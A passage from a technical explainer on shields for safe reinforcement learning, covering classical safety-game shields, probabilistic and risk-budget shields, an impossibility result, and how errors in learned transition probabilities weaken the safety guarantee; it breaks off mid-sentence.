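# Safety guarantees for shielded agents when the environment's dynamics are unknown or learned

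## What a shield does and what is proved when the model is known

A shield restricts or replaces the actions of a learning agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, so that a stated safety requirement holds in a given model of the environment. Within those limits, the agent learns as it otherwise would. A shield comes with a proof that the agent never violates the requirement or, in later variants, that it does so with at most a stated probability. Penalising dangerous actions in the agent's reward provides no such guarantee.

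The proof is about the model, so a shield offers no protection where the model omits something that matters for safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists this first among the method's drawbacks. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, a requirement "seldom met in practice". It therefore matters where exactly the proof uses the model.

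### The model and the requirement

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the MDP and finds a policy by trial and error. At each step it observes the state, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. This is dangerous because an unshielded agent discovers that an action is disastrous by taking it, and any penalty comes afterwards.

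The simplest safety requirement is a set of bad states that the system must never enter. Many requirements concern sequences of events, and designers express these in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the part of this language that expresses safety. A requirement belongs to that part if every violation becomes definite after finitely many steps. "Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is therefore a safety requirement, but "The drone eventually arrives" is not, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

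A standard algorithm translates such a formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads one observation and one action per step and moves to an error state as soon as the formula fails. For the valve, the automaton's state records the time since the last switch. Adding this record to the environment's state turns a requirement about history back into a set of bad states, so a method that handles bad states also handles temporal formulas.

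### Building the shield

Bloem, Könighofer and others introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond to a continuing stream of inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their construction uses the safety automaton and a safety abstraction, which is a reduced model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the safety requirement.

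Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but how the heater's consumption depends on the water level is not known beforehand. The abstraction leaves out energy. It tracks the water level and allows any change within the stated bounds.

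An observer function maps each full state of the MDP to a label, and the abstraction is an automaton that reads pairs of labels and actions. The abstraction must not enter its error state on any sequence of labels and actions that the real MDP can produce, but it may also admit sequences that the MDP never produces. It can be very coarse. In a driving simulation from the same paper, four variables describe the car's position and heading, while the shield's label records only which side of the car lies within 60 pixels of a wall.

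The construction first combines the two automata into a product whose states are pairs (q, m), where q is the state of the safety automaton and m is the state of the abstraction. Each step updates both. The agent then plays a safety game against the environment on these pairs. The environment picks the next label, the agent picks an action, and the agent wins if the play stays in safe pairs forever. The game treats the environment as an opponent, so it may pick any label the abstraction permits, however improbable.

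The next step is to solve the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states, D₀. Each set Dᵢ₊₁ contains Dᵢ and every state from which the environment can force the play into Dᵢ in one step, whatever the agent does. Dᵢ is therefore the set of states from which the environment can force a failure within i steps (*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, 2014). The process stops because the sets only grow and there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

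The last step reads off the allowed actions. In product state g, after label l, the shield allows the set

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next product state. For the tank this yields a rule that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A valve that opens at 94 must stay open for three seconds, can let in 6 litres in that time, and may bring the level to the forbidden 100. At 94 litres nothing is wrong yet, but a rule that waited for the brim would come too late. The product game for the tank has 602 states, and the synthesis of the shield took less than a second.

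If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the abstraction enters its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues count every such case in the product as a win for the agent and merge these cases into what they call a paradise state. This is reasonable, because the shield only has to work in environments that the abstraction covers, and counting excluded events as losses would block actions unnecessarily. But the agent can no longer lose from the paradise state, so a shield that reaches it permits every action from then on. This matters a good deal when the dynamics are uncertain, because the construction does not make the shield more cautious when the environment departs from the model, and an engineer who wants that behavior has to add it.

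Current software automates most of this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit for simulated grid worlds. The toolkit generates the model from the environment with a single call, computes the risk of every state-action pair once before training, and then marks each action as permitted or forbidden at every step. Users don't have to write the model or even inspect it. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the model comes from the same environment in which the agent acts, but no such call can generate a model of a real warehouse floor.

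### Two placements

In preemptive shielding (or pre-shielding), the shield gives the agent the set of allowed actions and the agent picks one. In post-posed shielding (or post-shielding), the agent picks any action, and the shield replaces it with an allowed one if it is not in the set. The abstract of the 2018 AAAI version of Alshiekh and colleagues' paper describes only post-posed shielding. Both methods use the same winning region and give the same guarantee, so the choice between them depends on the learning algorithm.

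A shield that gives the agent a restricted list of actions requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Könighofer and colleagues point out that common methods such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have versions that do. A shield that corrects the agent's actions works with any agent, including one whose policy is already fixed, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either punish the action the agent proposed or assign it the reward for the replacement. If the proposed action gets the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even with punishment, Alshiekh and colleagues find no guarantee that such actions disappear from the final policy, and they conclude that a correcting shield has to stay on after training.

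### The proof

A correct shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and no run of the shielded system violates the requirement. Both properties follow by induction. Suppose the current state lies in W. Then for every label that the environment can present, some action leads to a state in W, since otherwise the backward computation would have removed the current state. So the allowed set is not empty, and every action in it leads to W by definition. A run that starts in W therefore never leaves it, and the safety automaton can reach its error state only if the abstraction has already failed.

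This induction doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it applies even to a neural network that has just begun training or an agent that is trying to cause an accident. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states that all outcomes of any strategy under the shield are safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call shielding policy-agnostic for the same reason, and contrast it with methods that train a policy together with a certificate of its safety.

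Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose it blocks action a after some history. One can build an MDP from the abstraction in which every continuation that the abstraction permits has positive probability. This MDP is consistent with everything observed so far, and in it taking a leads to a violation with positive probability no matter what the agent does later. A shield that allowed a would therefore fail in an environment it is supposed to cover. They write out the argument for the preemptive case; *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, covers both placements of the shield.

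The claim is relative to the abstraction. A blocked action may be harmless in the real environment, but the shield lacks the information to identify such cases. A coarser abstraction preserves the safety proof but makes the shield block more actions.

The shield and the MDP together form another MDP with the unsafe actions removed. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with a shield, provided that it has access to the shield's state and that the shield's substitutions follow a fixed rule. In the experiments, shielding often helped. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The experimenters could construct correct abstractions of these environments, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact. The results confirm that the construction works when its premises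 hold, but they do not measure how often that happens.

### Why the probabilities drop out

The construction does not use the MDP's probabilities, because whether a policy can violate a "never" requirement depends only on which choices and transitions are possible. A policy reaches a bad state with positive probability exactly when some finite path leads there and every choice and transition along it has positive probability. Könighofer and colleagues make this explicit by deleting the probabilities from the MDP's edges and letting the opponent choose the edge. This leaves the transition graph, which records which next states are possible after each action. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on the same fact for models that give each probability only as a range. If every candidate distribution makes the same next states possible, any of them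 can be used for this kind of analysis.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) establishes how accurate the model's graph must be when an agent sees only part of the state. If the graph contains every real transition, and perhaps some that do not exist, a shield that keeps the agent out of bad states in the model also does so in the real system. If the agent must also reach a goal, the theorem requires the exact graph, since a transition that does not exist might be the model's only route to the goal. Under weaker assumptions, according to the paper, the same hard guarantees are generally impossible. A classical shield can therefore be unsafe if the graph lacks a real transition, while extra transitions make it more restrictive than necessary.

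### What the proof assumes

The induction is short and hard to fault. What can fail is one of its premises.

1. The safety abstraction covers every transition that the real environment can make. If the floor is sometimes wet and the abstraction contains no slipping, the backward computation misses the states from which a slip leads to an accident. This is the premise that unknown or learned dynamics put in doubt.

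2. The shield reads the current state and labels it correctly. A shield can keep a system out of every state that carries the label "collision", but it cannot make a vision system recognise an obstacle, as Könighofer and colleagues note. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, on the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent learned from screen images while the shield took its inputs, such as depth and oxygen, straight from the simulator's internal state. A physical submarine has only its sensors.

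3. The formal requirement captures what its author meant. The formula for the water tank is about levels and valve timing, and a tank full of cold water satisfies it. Nor does a safety requirement make the agent achieve anything. A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, but actual arrival needs a further assumption about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying every allowed action.

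4. The run starts in a state from which safety is possible, that is, in the winning region. Outside it the environment can force a violation and no shield exists; the designer can only weaken the requirement. A disturbance that the model lacks may also push a running system out of the region. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for that case, such as braking or landing. It is a sensible precaution, though the proof no longer stands behind it.

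5. Every action passes through the shield before it takes effect, during training and afterwards. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens otherwise on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. In most of their experiments the policies learned under a shield behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one, even when the shield had penalised each blocked action. Carr and colleagues report better results from switching the shield off gradually. Since the two findings conflict and no theorem covers the agent on its own, removing a shield calls for a fresh safety case. Timing matters too: a shield that computes its verdicts during operation must finish before the agent acts, or the agent needs a harmless way to wait.

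### A robot with two lanes

A small example shows how strict the classical shield is. A robot makes 100 moves, choosing a slow lane or a fast lane for each. The slow lane carries no risk. Each move in the fast lane has a true chance of 0.002 of dropping the robot into a pit, which ends the run. The operator tolerates a fall in at most 10% of runs, so the violation probability, the chance that a run reaches a bad state, must be at most a threshold p = 0.1.

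The MDP has states 0 to 100, which count completed moves, and one bad state, the pit. From any state k below 100, the slow lane leads to k + 1 with probability 1. The fast lane leads to k + 1 with probability 0.998 and to the pit with probability 0.002.

The backward computation starts with D₀ = {pit}. A state k joins the losing states only if both lanes can lead to the pit. The slow lane never does, so no state joins and the computation stops at once, leaving all the counting states in the winning region. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state lies in that region, so it allows the slow lane. It blocks the fast lane at each of the 100 moves because that lane can lead to the pit.

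The shield uses neither the 0.002 chance of a fall per move nor the operator's 10% limit. It would forbid the fast lane even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion, or if the operator tolerated falls in half of all runs. Yet a robot that took the fast lane for one move would fall in 0.2% of runs, and one that took it for ten moves would fall in about 2% (1 − 0.998¹⁰), both far below the limit. Heck and colleagues note that a classical shield may block most actions, because even a tiny probability of later harm is enough to rule an action out. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being displaced by wind at each cell. A shield that tolerated no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone all the way around a building, and the drone earned a lower final reward than it did under shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or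 5%. A shield can make use of the operator's 10% only if it takes the probabilities into account.

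## Deciding what the shield must guarantee: total risk or risk per action

The operator's 10% limit for the two-lane robot applies to total risk, the probability of a violation during a whole run. A shield acts on one move at a time, so its designer needs a rule for allowing moves that keeps the total risk within the limit. The standard rule for probabilistic shields doesn't ensure this, even if every probability in the model is exact. A designer who doesn't know this may wrongly blame a learned model when the total risk exceeds the limit.

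### A threshold for each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a per-action threshold shield; the conference version followed in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. For each action a in the current state, a model checker (a program that computes such probabilities from an MDP) finds val(a), the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Let opt be the smallest of these values. The shield allows a if

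δ · val(a) ≤ opt,

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, and with δ = 0.5 an action may carry at most twice the risk of the safest one. Because the rule compares actions with each other, it always leaves at least one, even in a state where every option is dangerous.

In the two-lane example the slow lane carries no risk, so opt is 0 and the rule blocks the fast lane for every δ above 0, just as the classical shield does. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which limits the difference val(a) − opt instead of the ratio. Suppose it allows a difference of up to 0.01. A fast move followed only by slow ones ends in the pit with probability 0.002, so the shield allows the fast move. If the robot survives, it faces the same choice again, and the shield allows the next fast move for the same reason.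 A robot that takes the fast lane for all 100 moves falls with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18.1%, which is almost twice the limit on total risk.

Adjusting the threshold does not help, because any value below 0.002 blocks every fast move and any value from 0.002 upwards allows all of them. The highest total risk is therefore either 0 or 18.1%, and no threshold lets the robot use the 10% that the operator allows. Dividing the limit by the number of moves gives a valid bound, since 100 moves that each add at most 0.001 add at most 0.1 in total. But a fast move adds 0.002, so this shield also blocks every fast move, even when the robot has driven slowly for 90 moves and could drive fast for the last 10 without exceeding the limit.

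The flaw is that val(a) assumes the safest possible behavior after a, but the shield does not enforce this. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" can still lead to a violation with high probability. They also discuss the opposite rule, which computes each action's risk assuming the worst choices follow, and blocks the action if this risk exceeds a fixed threshold. They warn that this rule may leave the agent with no action. In the robot example, a threshold of 10% blocks both lanes on the first move, because even if the robot starts in the slow lane, 99 fast moves could follow, with a risk of 18.0%.

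Per-action shields can still be useful. In the smallest Pac-Man maze that Jansen and colleagues tried, with a single ghost, shielding raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These figures measure performance and do not bound the risk. The Pac-Man shield also used a model of the ghosts' behavior learned from observation, and its lookahead horizon was only ten steps. If a ghost catches a shielded Pac-Man, the cause could therefore be an error in the model or the short horizon, rather than the use of a per-action limit. The robot example rules out the first two explanations because its model is exact and its calculation covers the whole run.

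### Why one run is not enough information

Heck and colleagues ask how well any shield could do. They define a shield as a function that takes a history and the agent's choice and returns a choice, where a choice is a probability distribution over actions. The definition therefore covers agents that randomise. The history contains the states and actions so far and the distributions from which those actions were drawn. A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of the policy's choices.

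Ideally, a shield should be safe, meaning that the resulting behavior has a total risk of at most p whatever policy goes in. It should also be maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every policy whose total risk is already at most p. The classical shield has both properties when p = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

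Their proof is easiest to follow with p = 0.5. A fair coin toss starts each run and sends the agent into a left or a right room. In either room the agent can take a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a risky one, which leads to the bad state for certain. An agent that takes the risky action in either the left room or the right room, but not both, has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that takes it in both rooms has a total risk of 1.

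Now suppose the agent is in the left room and picks the risky action. The history is the same whatever the agent would have done in the right room.

- If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the agent that is risky only on the left, whose policy is safe.
- If the shield allows the action, it has to block the risky action in the right room, because otherwise the agent that is risky in both rooms gets through. It then interferes with the agent that is risky only on the right, whose policy is also safe.

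Total risk depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield observes only one path through it. Better data or more computing power would not change this, because the proof holds even when the shield has a perfect model.

### Assumptions about the runs that did not happen

A shield in this framework must therefore assume something about the rest of the tree. Let m(s) be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state s. The extra risk of a choice in s is how much it raises the violation probability above m(s), assuming the safest behavior afterward. A policy's total risk is m at the initial state plus the extra risk of every choice in the tree, each weighted by the probability that a run reaches that point.

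The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues adds up these weighted extra risks along the observed path and counts the rest of the tree as zero. It allows a choice as long as the sum stays at or below p − m(start), and afterwards permits only the safest actions. It never interferes with a safe policy, because the sum along one path cannot exceed the sum over the tree. But it guarantees only that, at every point, the choices so far could belong to some safe policy. In the two-room example, the risky action contributes 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 in either room, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows it in both rooms and the total risk is 1.

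The optimistic shield works well for the two-lane robot when the robot follows a fixed plan. After j fast moves the sum is 1 − 0.998ʲ, which is 9.9% for 52 moves and 10.1% for 53. The shield therefore permits 52 fast moves, at any point in the run, and forces the slow lane after that. This works because a fall ends the run, so a fixed plan has only one branch on which the run continues.

It fails if the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its first lane and then takes the fast lane for the remaining 99 moves. The toss creates two branches, each with a weight of about one half, and the sum along each branch reaches only about 9.1%. The shield therefore never intervenes, even though the robot falls in 18.1% of runs.

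The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible everywhere off the observed path. It tracks how far the agent's choices have lowered this worst case, and permits risky choices only once the worst-case total risk is at or below p. This shield is safe, but it may block an agent for as long as its choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. In the two rooms, it permits only the safe action. The robot has to drive slowly for 48 moves, after which the shield permits the fast lane for all 52 remaining moves. An urgent delivery at the start of the run would have to wait.

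### Shields that cannot safely allow more

Heck and colleagues place saturated shields between these two. A saturated shield is safe, and no other safe shield allows all the same policies and more. In the two-room example, each such shield can be described by a number c between 0 and 1. The agent may take the risky action with probability at most c in the left room and at most 1 − c in the right. With c = 1, the agent can always take the risky action in the left room but never in the right, and c = 0 reverses this. All of these shields use the full risk limit, and none is more permissive than another. The designer has to pick one without knowing which room will matter more to the agent.

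The general existence proof relies on the axiom of choice and provides no algorithm, so the paper also builds shields step by step from a log of histories and choices. The method starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions. For each logged choice, it computes the total risk of the worst policy the shield would allow with that choice added, and adds the choice only if this risk is at most p. Every intermediate shield is safe, and in the limit the process approaches a saturated shield. The order of the choices matters, because those of little use to the agent can use up risk that later ones need.

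The same procedure can run during operation, but only if the shield changes between runs and never within one. Suppose it updated at every step in the two-room example. In a run that goes left, adding the risky action on the left to the initial shield would be safe, so the procedure would permit it at once. In a run that goes right, it would start from the same initial shield and permit the risky action on the right for the same reason. Each shield is safe, yet the agent takes the risky action in whichever room it enters and always reaches the bad state. With updates between runs, the shield blocks a new choice the first time and can permit it from the next run on. Updating within a run is an easy mistake to make in an implementation, since checking each shield separately would not reveal it.

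### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery maps, the larger with about 87,000 states. Each model had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent in each model with three limits, for 36 combinations in total. The safest policy had a risk of zero in every model, so the original rule with the ratio behaved like the classical shield for every value of δ.

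The additive per-action shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In many others, it blocked everything the classical shield blocks. The table gives some of the results, with the risk first and then the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Model and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive per-action shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
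| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; about 100% | 5.0%; 84.8% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 0%; 2.0% | 10.0%; 20.2% |
| Smaller drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; about 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Larger drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

In the power-management task, the per-action shield left the risk at 47.9% even with a limit of 1%. On the larger drone map, it kept the risk within 20% and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but its construction did not guarantee this. The gain from the new shields also depends on the limit. On the smaller drone map with a limit of 1%, the shield built from the greedy agent's log allowed 21.8% of actions, barely more than the classical shield.

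The optimistic shield did badly with agents that randomise. On the larger drone map, with a 1% limit, the random agent reached a bad state in about 78% of simulated 50-step runs. The likely reason, as in the coin-toss calculation, is that randomising at every step makes each path very improbable, so the weighted sum along any path stays tiny. The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed little more than the classical one.

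Keeping track of history helped in most cases. In the corridor at the 10% limit, a log-built shield that used only the current state allowed 2.0% of actions, while the version with full histories allowed 20.2%. In the power-management task, the two did about equally well. The data and computation required were moderate. The shields built from logs used one million steps of data, although most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The version that updates between runs handled at least 700 queries per second with runs of 50 steps, and about 300 in the slowest case with runs of 200 steps.

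### Carrying a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different route and bring the agent into the bookkeeping. Their risk-budget shield extends every state s of the MDP with a number q, the violation probability that the agent may still incur from there on. A run starts with q = p. With each action a, the agent also names a budget α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the combination if

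Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a, and the sum runs over all next states. When the run arrives in s′, the number α(s′) becomes the new q. If the agent randomises, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

The function β is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from each state, and it is 1 for bad states. An upper bound is needed because value iteration, the usual method for computing such probabilities, approaches them from below. If it stops early, the shield might assign a state a budget that no policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. They further require that in every state some action satisfies Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s). Since q is never below β(s), the agent can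 always take that action and set the next budgets to β, so it never runs out of permitted actions.

Induction on the number of steps shows that total risk stays at or below p. A run in a safe state has no chance of a violation within zero steps, so the risk is at most the budget q. If the risk within n steps is at most the budget for every state and budget, then the risk within n + 1 steps is an average, over the next states s′, of risks that are at most α(s′), with bad states counting as 1. By the first condition, this average is at most q. The bound therefore holds for every number of steps and in the limit. Since q is p at the start of the run, total risk is at most p.

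For the robot, β is 0 in every counting state and 1 in the pit. A slow move leaves the budget as it is. A fast move has to set aside 0.002 · 1 for the pit, which leaves a surviving robot with a budget of

q′ = (q − 0.002) / 0.998.

The first fast move reduces the budget from 0.1 to 0.0982. After 52 fast moves, whenever they occur in the run, about 0.00126 is left. A 53rd would need 0.002, so the shield doesn't let the robot choose it with certainty, but the robot may still take the fast lane with a probability of about 0.63. The coin toss that defeated the optimistic shield gains nothing here. Choosing the first lane by a fair coin carries an average risk of 0.001 and leaves a budget of 0.0991, which is enough for 52 more fast moves instead of 99.

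Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy in the extended MDP earns as much reward as the best policy with total risk at most p. If β is approximate and some policy has total risk strictly below p, the reward approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate.

Agents were trained under the shield with proximal policy optimisation in several grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man whose safety abstraction has more than 100,000 states. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agents stayed within them throughout training. Two widely used methods that build the constraint into training, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian penalty, learned to respect the limits but failed to optimise the reward. When the limit was raised to 50%, constrained policy optimisation reached the optimum in the two simplest tasks, though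 more slowly. In most tasks, training took slightly longer with the risk-budget shield than without a shield, because the agent must choose budgets as well as actions. It took much longer in a task where the unshielded agent could walk straight past a lava field but the shielded agent had to find the bridge.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not rule this out

At first sight the two papers contradict each other. One proves that no shield can be safe and still allow every safe policy, and the other describes a safe shield under which the best safe policy is always available. The two-room example shows how both can be right. Before the coin lands, the agent has to divide its budget so that

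0.5 · α(left) + 0.5 · α(right) ≤ 0.5.

An agent that plans to be risky only in the left room names 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and one that plans to be risky only in the right room names the reverse. To be risky in both rooms, an agent would have to name 1 for each, which the shield rejects because the average is 1.

The impossibility proof depends on a safe agent and an unsafe agent arriving in the left room with the same history and making the same choice, so that the shield has to treat them alike. Under the risk-budget shield, they cannot arrive with the same budget and both carry out their plans. The safe agent, which is risky only on the left, arrives with a budget of 1. If the unsafe agent, which plans to be risky in both rooms, also assigns 1 to the left, it has 0 for the right and cannot carry out its plan there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this freedom to assign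 budgets in their optimality proof. They take an arbitrary safe policy and set its budget for each next state to its true violation probability from there. These budgets satisfy the shield's conditions, so the shield excludes no safe policy.

A shield, as Heck and colleagues define it, receives only a history and a choice, so it cannot receive such a declaration. If a designer fixes the division in advance, say c for the left room and 1 − c for the right, the risk-budget shield meets their definition and the theorem applies to it. In this example, it is then the saturated shield with the number c. Heck and colleagues mention the risk-budget method only briefly, among methods that train policies to "account for their own safety budget", which is consistent with this reading.

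The choice between the two designs therefore depends on the agent. A finished controller that outputs only actions cannot also output budgets, so it needs a fixed division of the risk budget or a shield built from its logs, and either option will block some safe behavior. An agent that trains under the shield can learn to divide the budget well. A bad division wastes some of the budget, but the bound on total risk still holds.

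Both guarantees assume that the shield has the true probabilities, whether it uses them to check a budget or to evaluate a logged choice. One wrong probability can make even the budget shield fail. If each fast move actually had a 0.004 chance of a fall, the 52 moves that the shield permits would end in the pit in 18.8% of runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the risk-budget idea to robust MDPs.

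## Working out what estimation error does to the guarantee

The transition probabilities in a shield's model usually come from counts. Suppose the robot's operator records 1,000 fast moves and sees one fall. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the chance of a fall is the observed frequency, 0.001. This is a point estimate, a single value with no measure of its uncertainty. If the true chance of a fall were 0.002, the operator would still have a 27% chance of seeing exactly one fall in 1,000 moves.

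The safety proof for a shield built on this estimate is valid only for the estimated model. The operator needs to know how far the true violation probability can exceed the proven one.

### The error in a single step

For one action in one state, let P(s′) be the true probability of each next state s′ and P̂(s′) the estimate. Their total variation distance is

TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|.

The total variation distance between P and P̂ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible next state in common. For the fast lane, the probabilities of the pit and of survival are each off by 0.001, so the distance is 0.001.

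Let η be the largest such distance over all states and actions. The average distance cannot replace η, because one badly estimated transition among thousands of accurate ones hardly changes the average. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, track the average distance during training. This average changed most at the first model update and little afterwards, although the estimates for transitions the agent kept using continued to improve.

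### How the errors add up over a run

If no step has an error above η, the violation probability over T steps changes by at most Tη. To prove this, fix a policy. Let Vₙ(s) be the true probability of reaching a bad state within n steps of s, and let V̂ₙ(s) be the same probability in the estimated model.

1. With no steps left, both probabilities are 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, so they are equal.

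2. Suppose they differ by at most nη in every state. In a bad state both stay at 1. In any other state, Vₙ₊₁ is the average of Vₙ over the next states under P, and V̂ₙ₊₁ is the average of V̂ₙ under P̂. The difference between them is therefore

 Σ P(s′) · [Vₙ(s′) − V̂ₙ(s′)] + Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] · V̂ₙ(s′).

3. The first sum is an average of differences that are each at most nη. The second is at most η, because V̂ₙ lies between 0 and 1 and the two distributions are at most η apart. Together they come to at most (n + 1)η.

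If the policy randomises, the same argument applies to the average over its actions. If the policy depends on the past, as it does under a risk-budget shield, the argument uses histories instead of states. Abate, Redig and Tkachev (2014), in *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation*, prove the bound for processes whose next step may depend on the whole history.

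Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result a simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). The original lemma concerns total reward, and its error term grows with the square of the effective horizon because a longer run has more steps that can go wrong and more reward to lose. A violation probability never exceeds 1, so its error term grows only linearly with T.

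The bound holds for every policy, so it covers whatever policy the agent learns under the shield. It also implies, by an argument that Lobel and Parr give for rewards, that the policy the shield picks as safest in the estimated model has a true risk at most 2Tη above the lowest achievable.

### What the bound is worth to the robot

In the estimated model, a robot that takes the fast lane for all 100 moves falls in 9.5% of runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), just under the operator's 10% limit. In reality it falls in 18.1%. A risk-budget shield would not intervene, because at an estimated risk of 0.001 per move, a 10% budget allows 105 fast moves. The gap of 8.6 percentage points is within the bound of 100 · 0.001, or 10 points.

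An engineer who knows η can allow for the error by building the shield for the stricter limit p − Tη. With η = 0.001 that limit is zero, so the robot may not use the fast lane at all. If better data reduce η to 0.0005 and raise the estimate to 0.0015, the limit in the estimated model is 5%, and the shield permits 34 fast moves, with a true risk of 6.6%. With exact probabilities it would have permitted 52, so an error of 0.05 percentage points per move removes about a third of the robot's fast moves. Some of this loss is avoidable, because the bound allows for an error on all 100 moves when only the fast ones have any. A robust MDP allows for each action's uncertainty separately.

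The bound itself can be tightened slightly. Imagine running both models side by side on shared random numbers, so that they make the same transition whenever possible. At each step they part with probability at most η, so they stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ. While they are together, either both runs have reached a bad state or neither has. The violation probabilities therefore differ by at most

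1 − (1 − η)ᵀ.

Abate and colleagues prove this bound with such a pairing of the two processes, and Lobel and Parr derive it from the overlap between the two distributions. Both papers leave out the factor ½ when they measure distance, so their figures must be halved before use in these formulas. For the robot, the sharper bound is only slightly lower than Tη, at 9.5 points instead of 10. With η = 0.02, however, the sharper bound is 86.7 points, while Tη is a meaningless 200.

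No better bound is possible from η and T alone. If the operator had estimated the chance of a fall at 0 when it was really 0.001, the error over 100 fast moves would be exactly 9.5 points. Abate and colleagues give a similar two-state example. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from how the model is learned, not from a cleverer analysis of the same error.

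### Runs without a time limit

Some requirements have no last step, for example that a robot must never fall however long it operates. As T grows, Tη passes 1 and the sharper bound approaches 1, even for a tiny η, so neither bound limits the error for these requirements.

Better proofs would not remove this problem, because an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can change the risk from 0 to 1. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) compares two models with two states each. In one, the system stays in its initial state forever. In the other, it moves to the second state with probability ε at each step. If the second state is bad, the risk is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, however small ε is.

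The difference takes a long time to appear. If ε is one in a million, a run of 100 steps has a 0.01% chance of reaching the bad state, but a run of ten million steps almost certainly reaches it. A model can therefore pass every test of realistic length and still be completely wrong about what happens over an unlimited horizon.

The jump occurs because the two models have different transition graphs. Chatterjee proves that it cannot happen if the graphs are the same. Let n be the number of states and r the largest factor by which any transition probability differs between the models. Then the best achievable probability of meeting the requirement differs by at most

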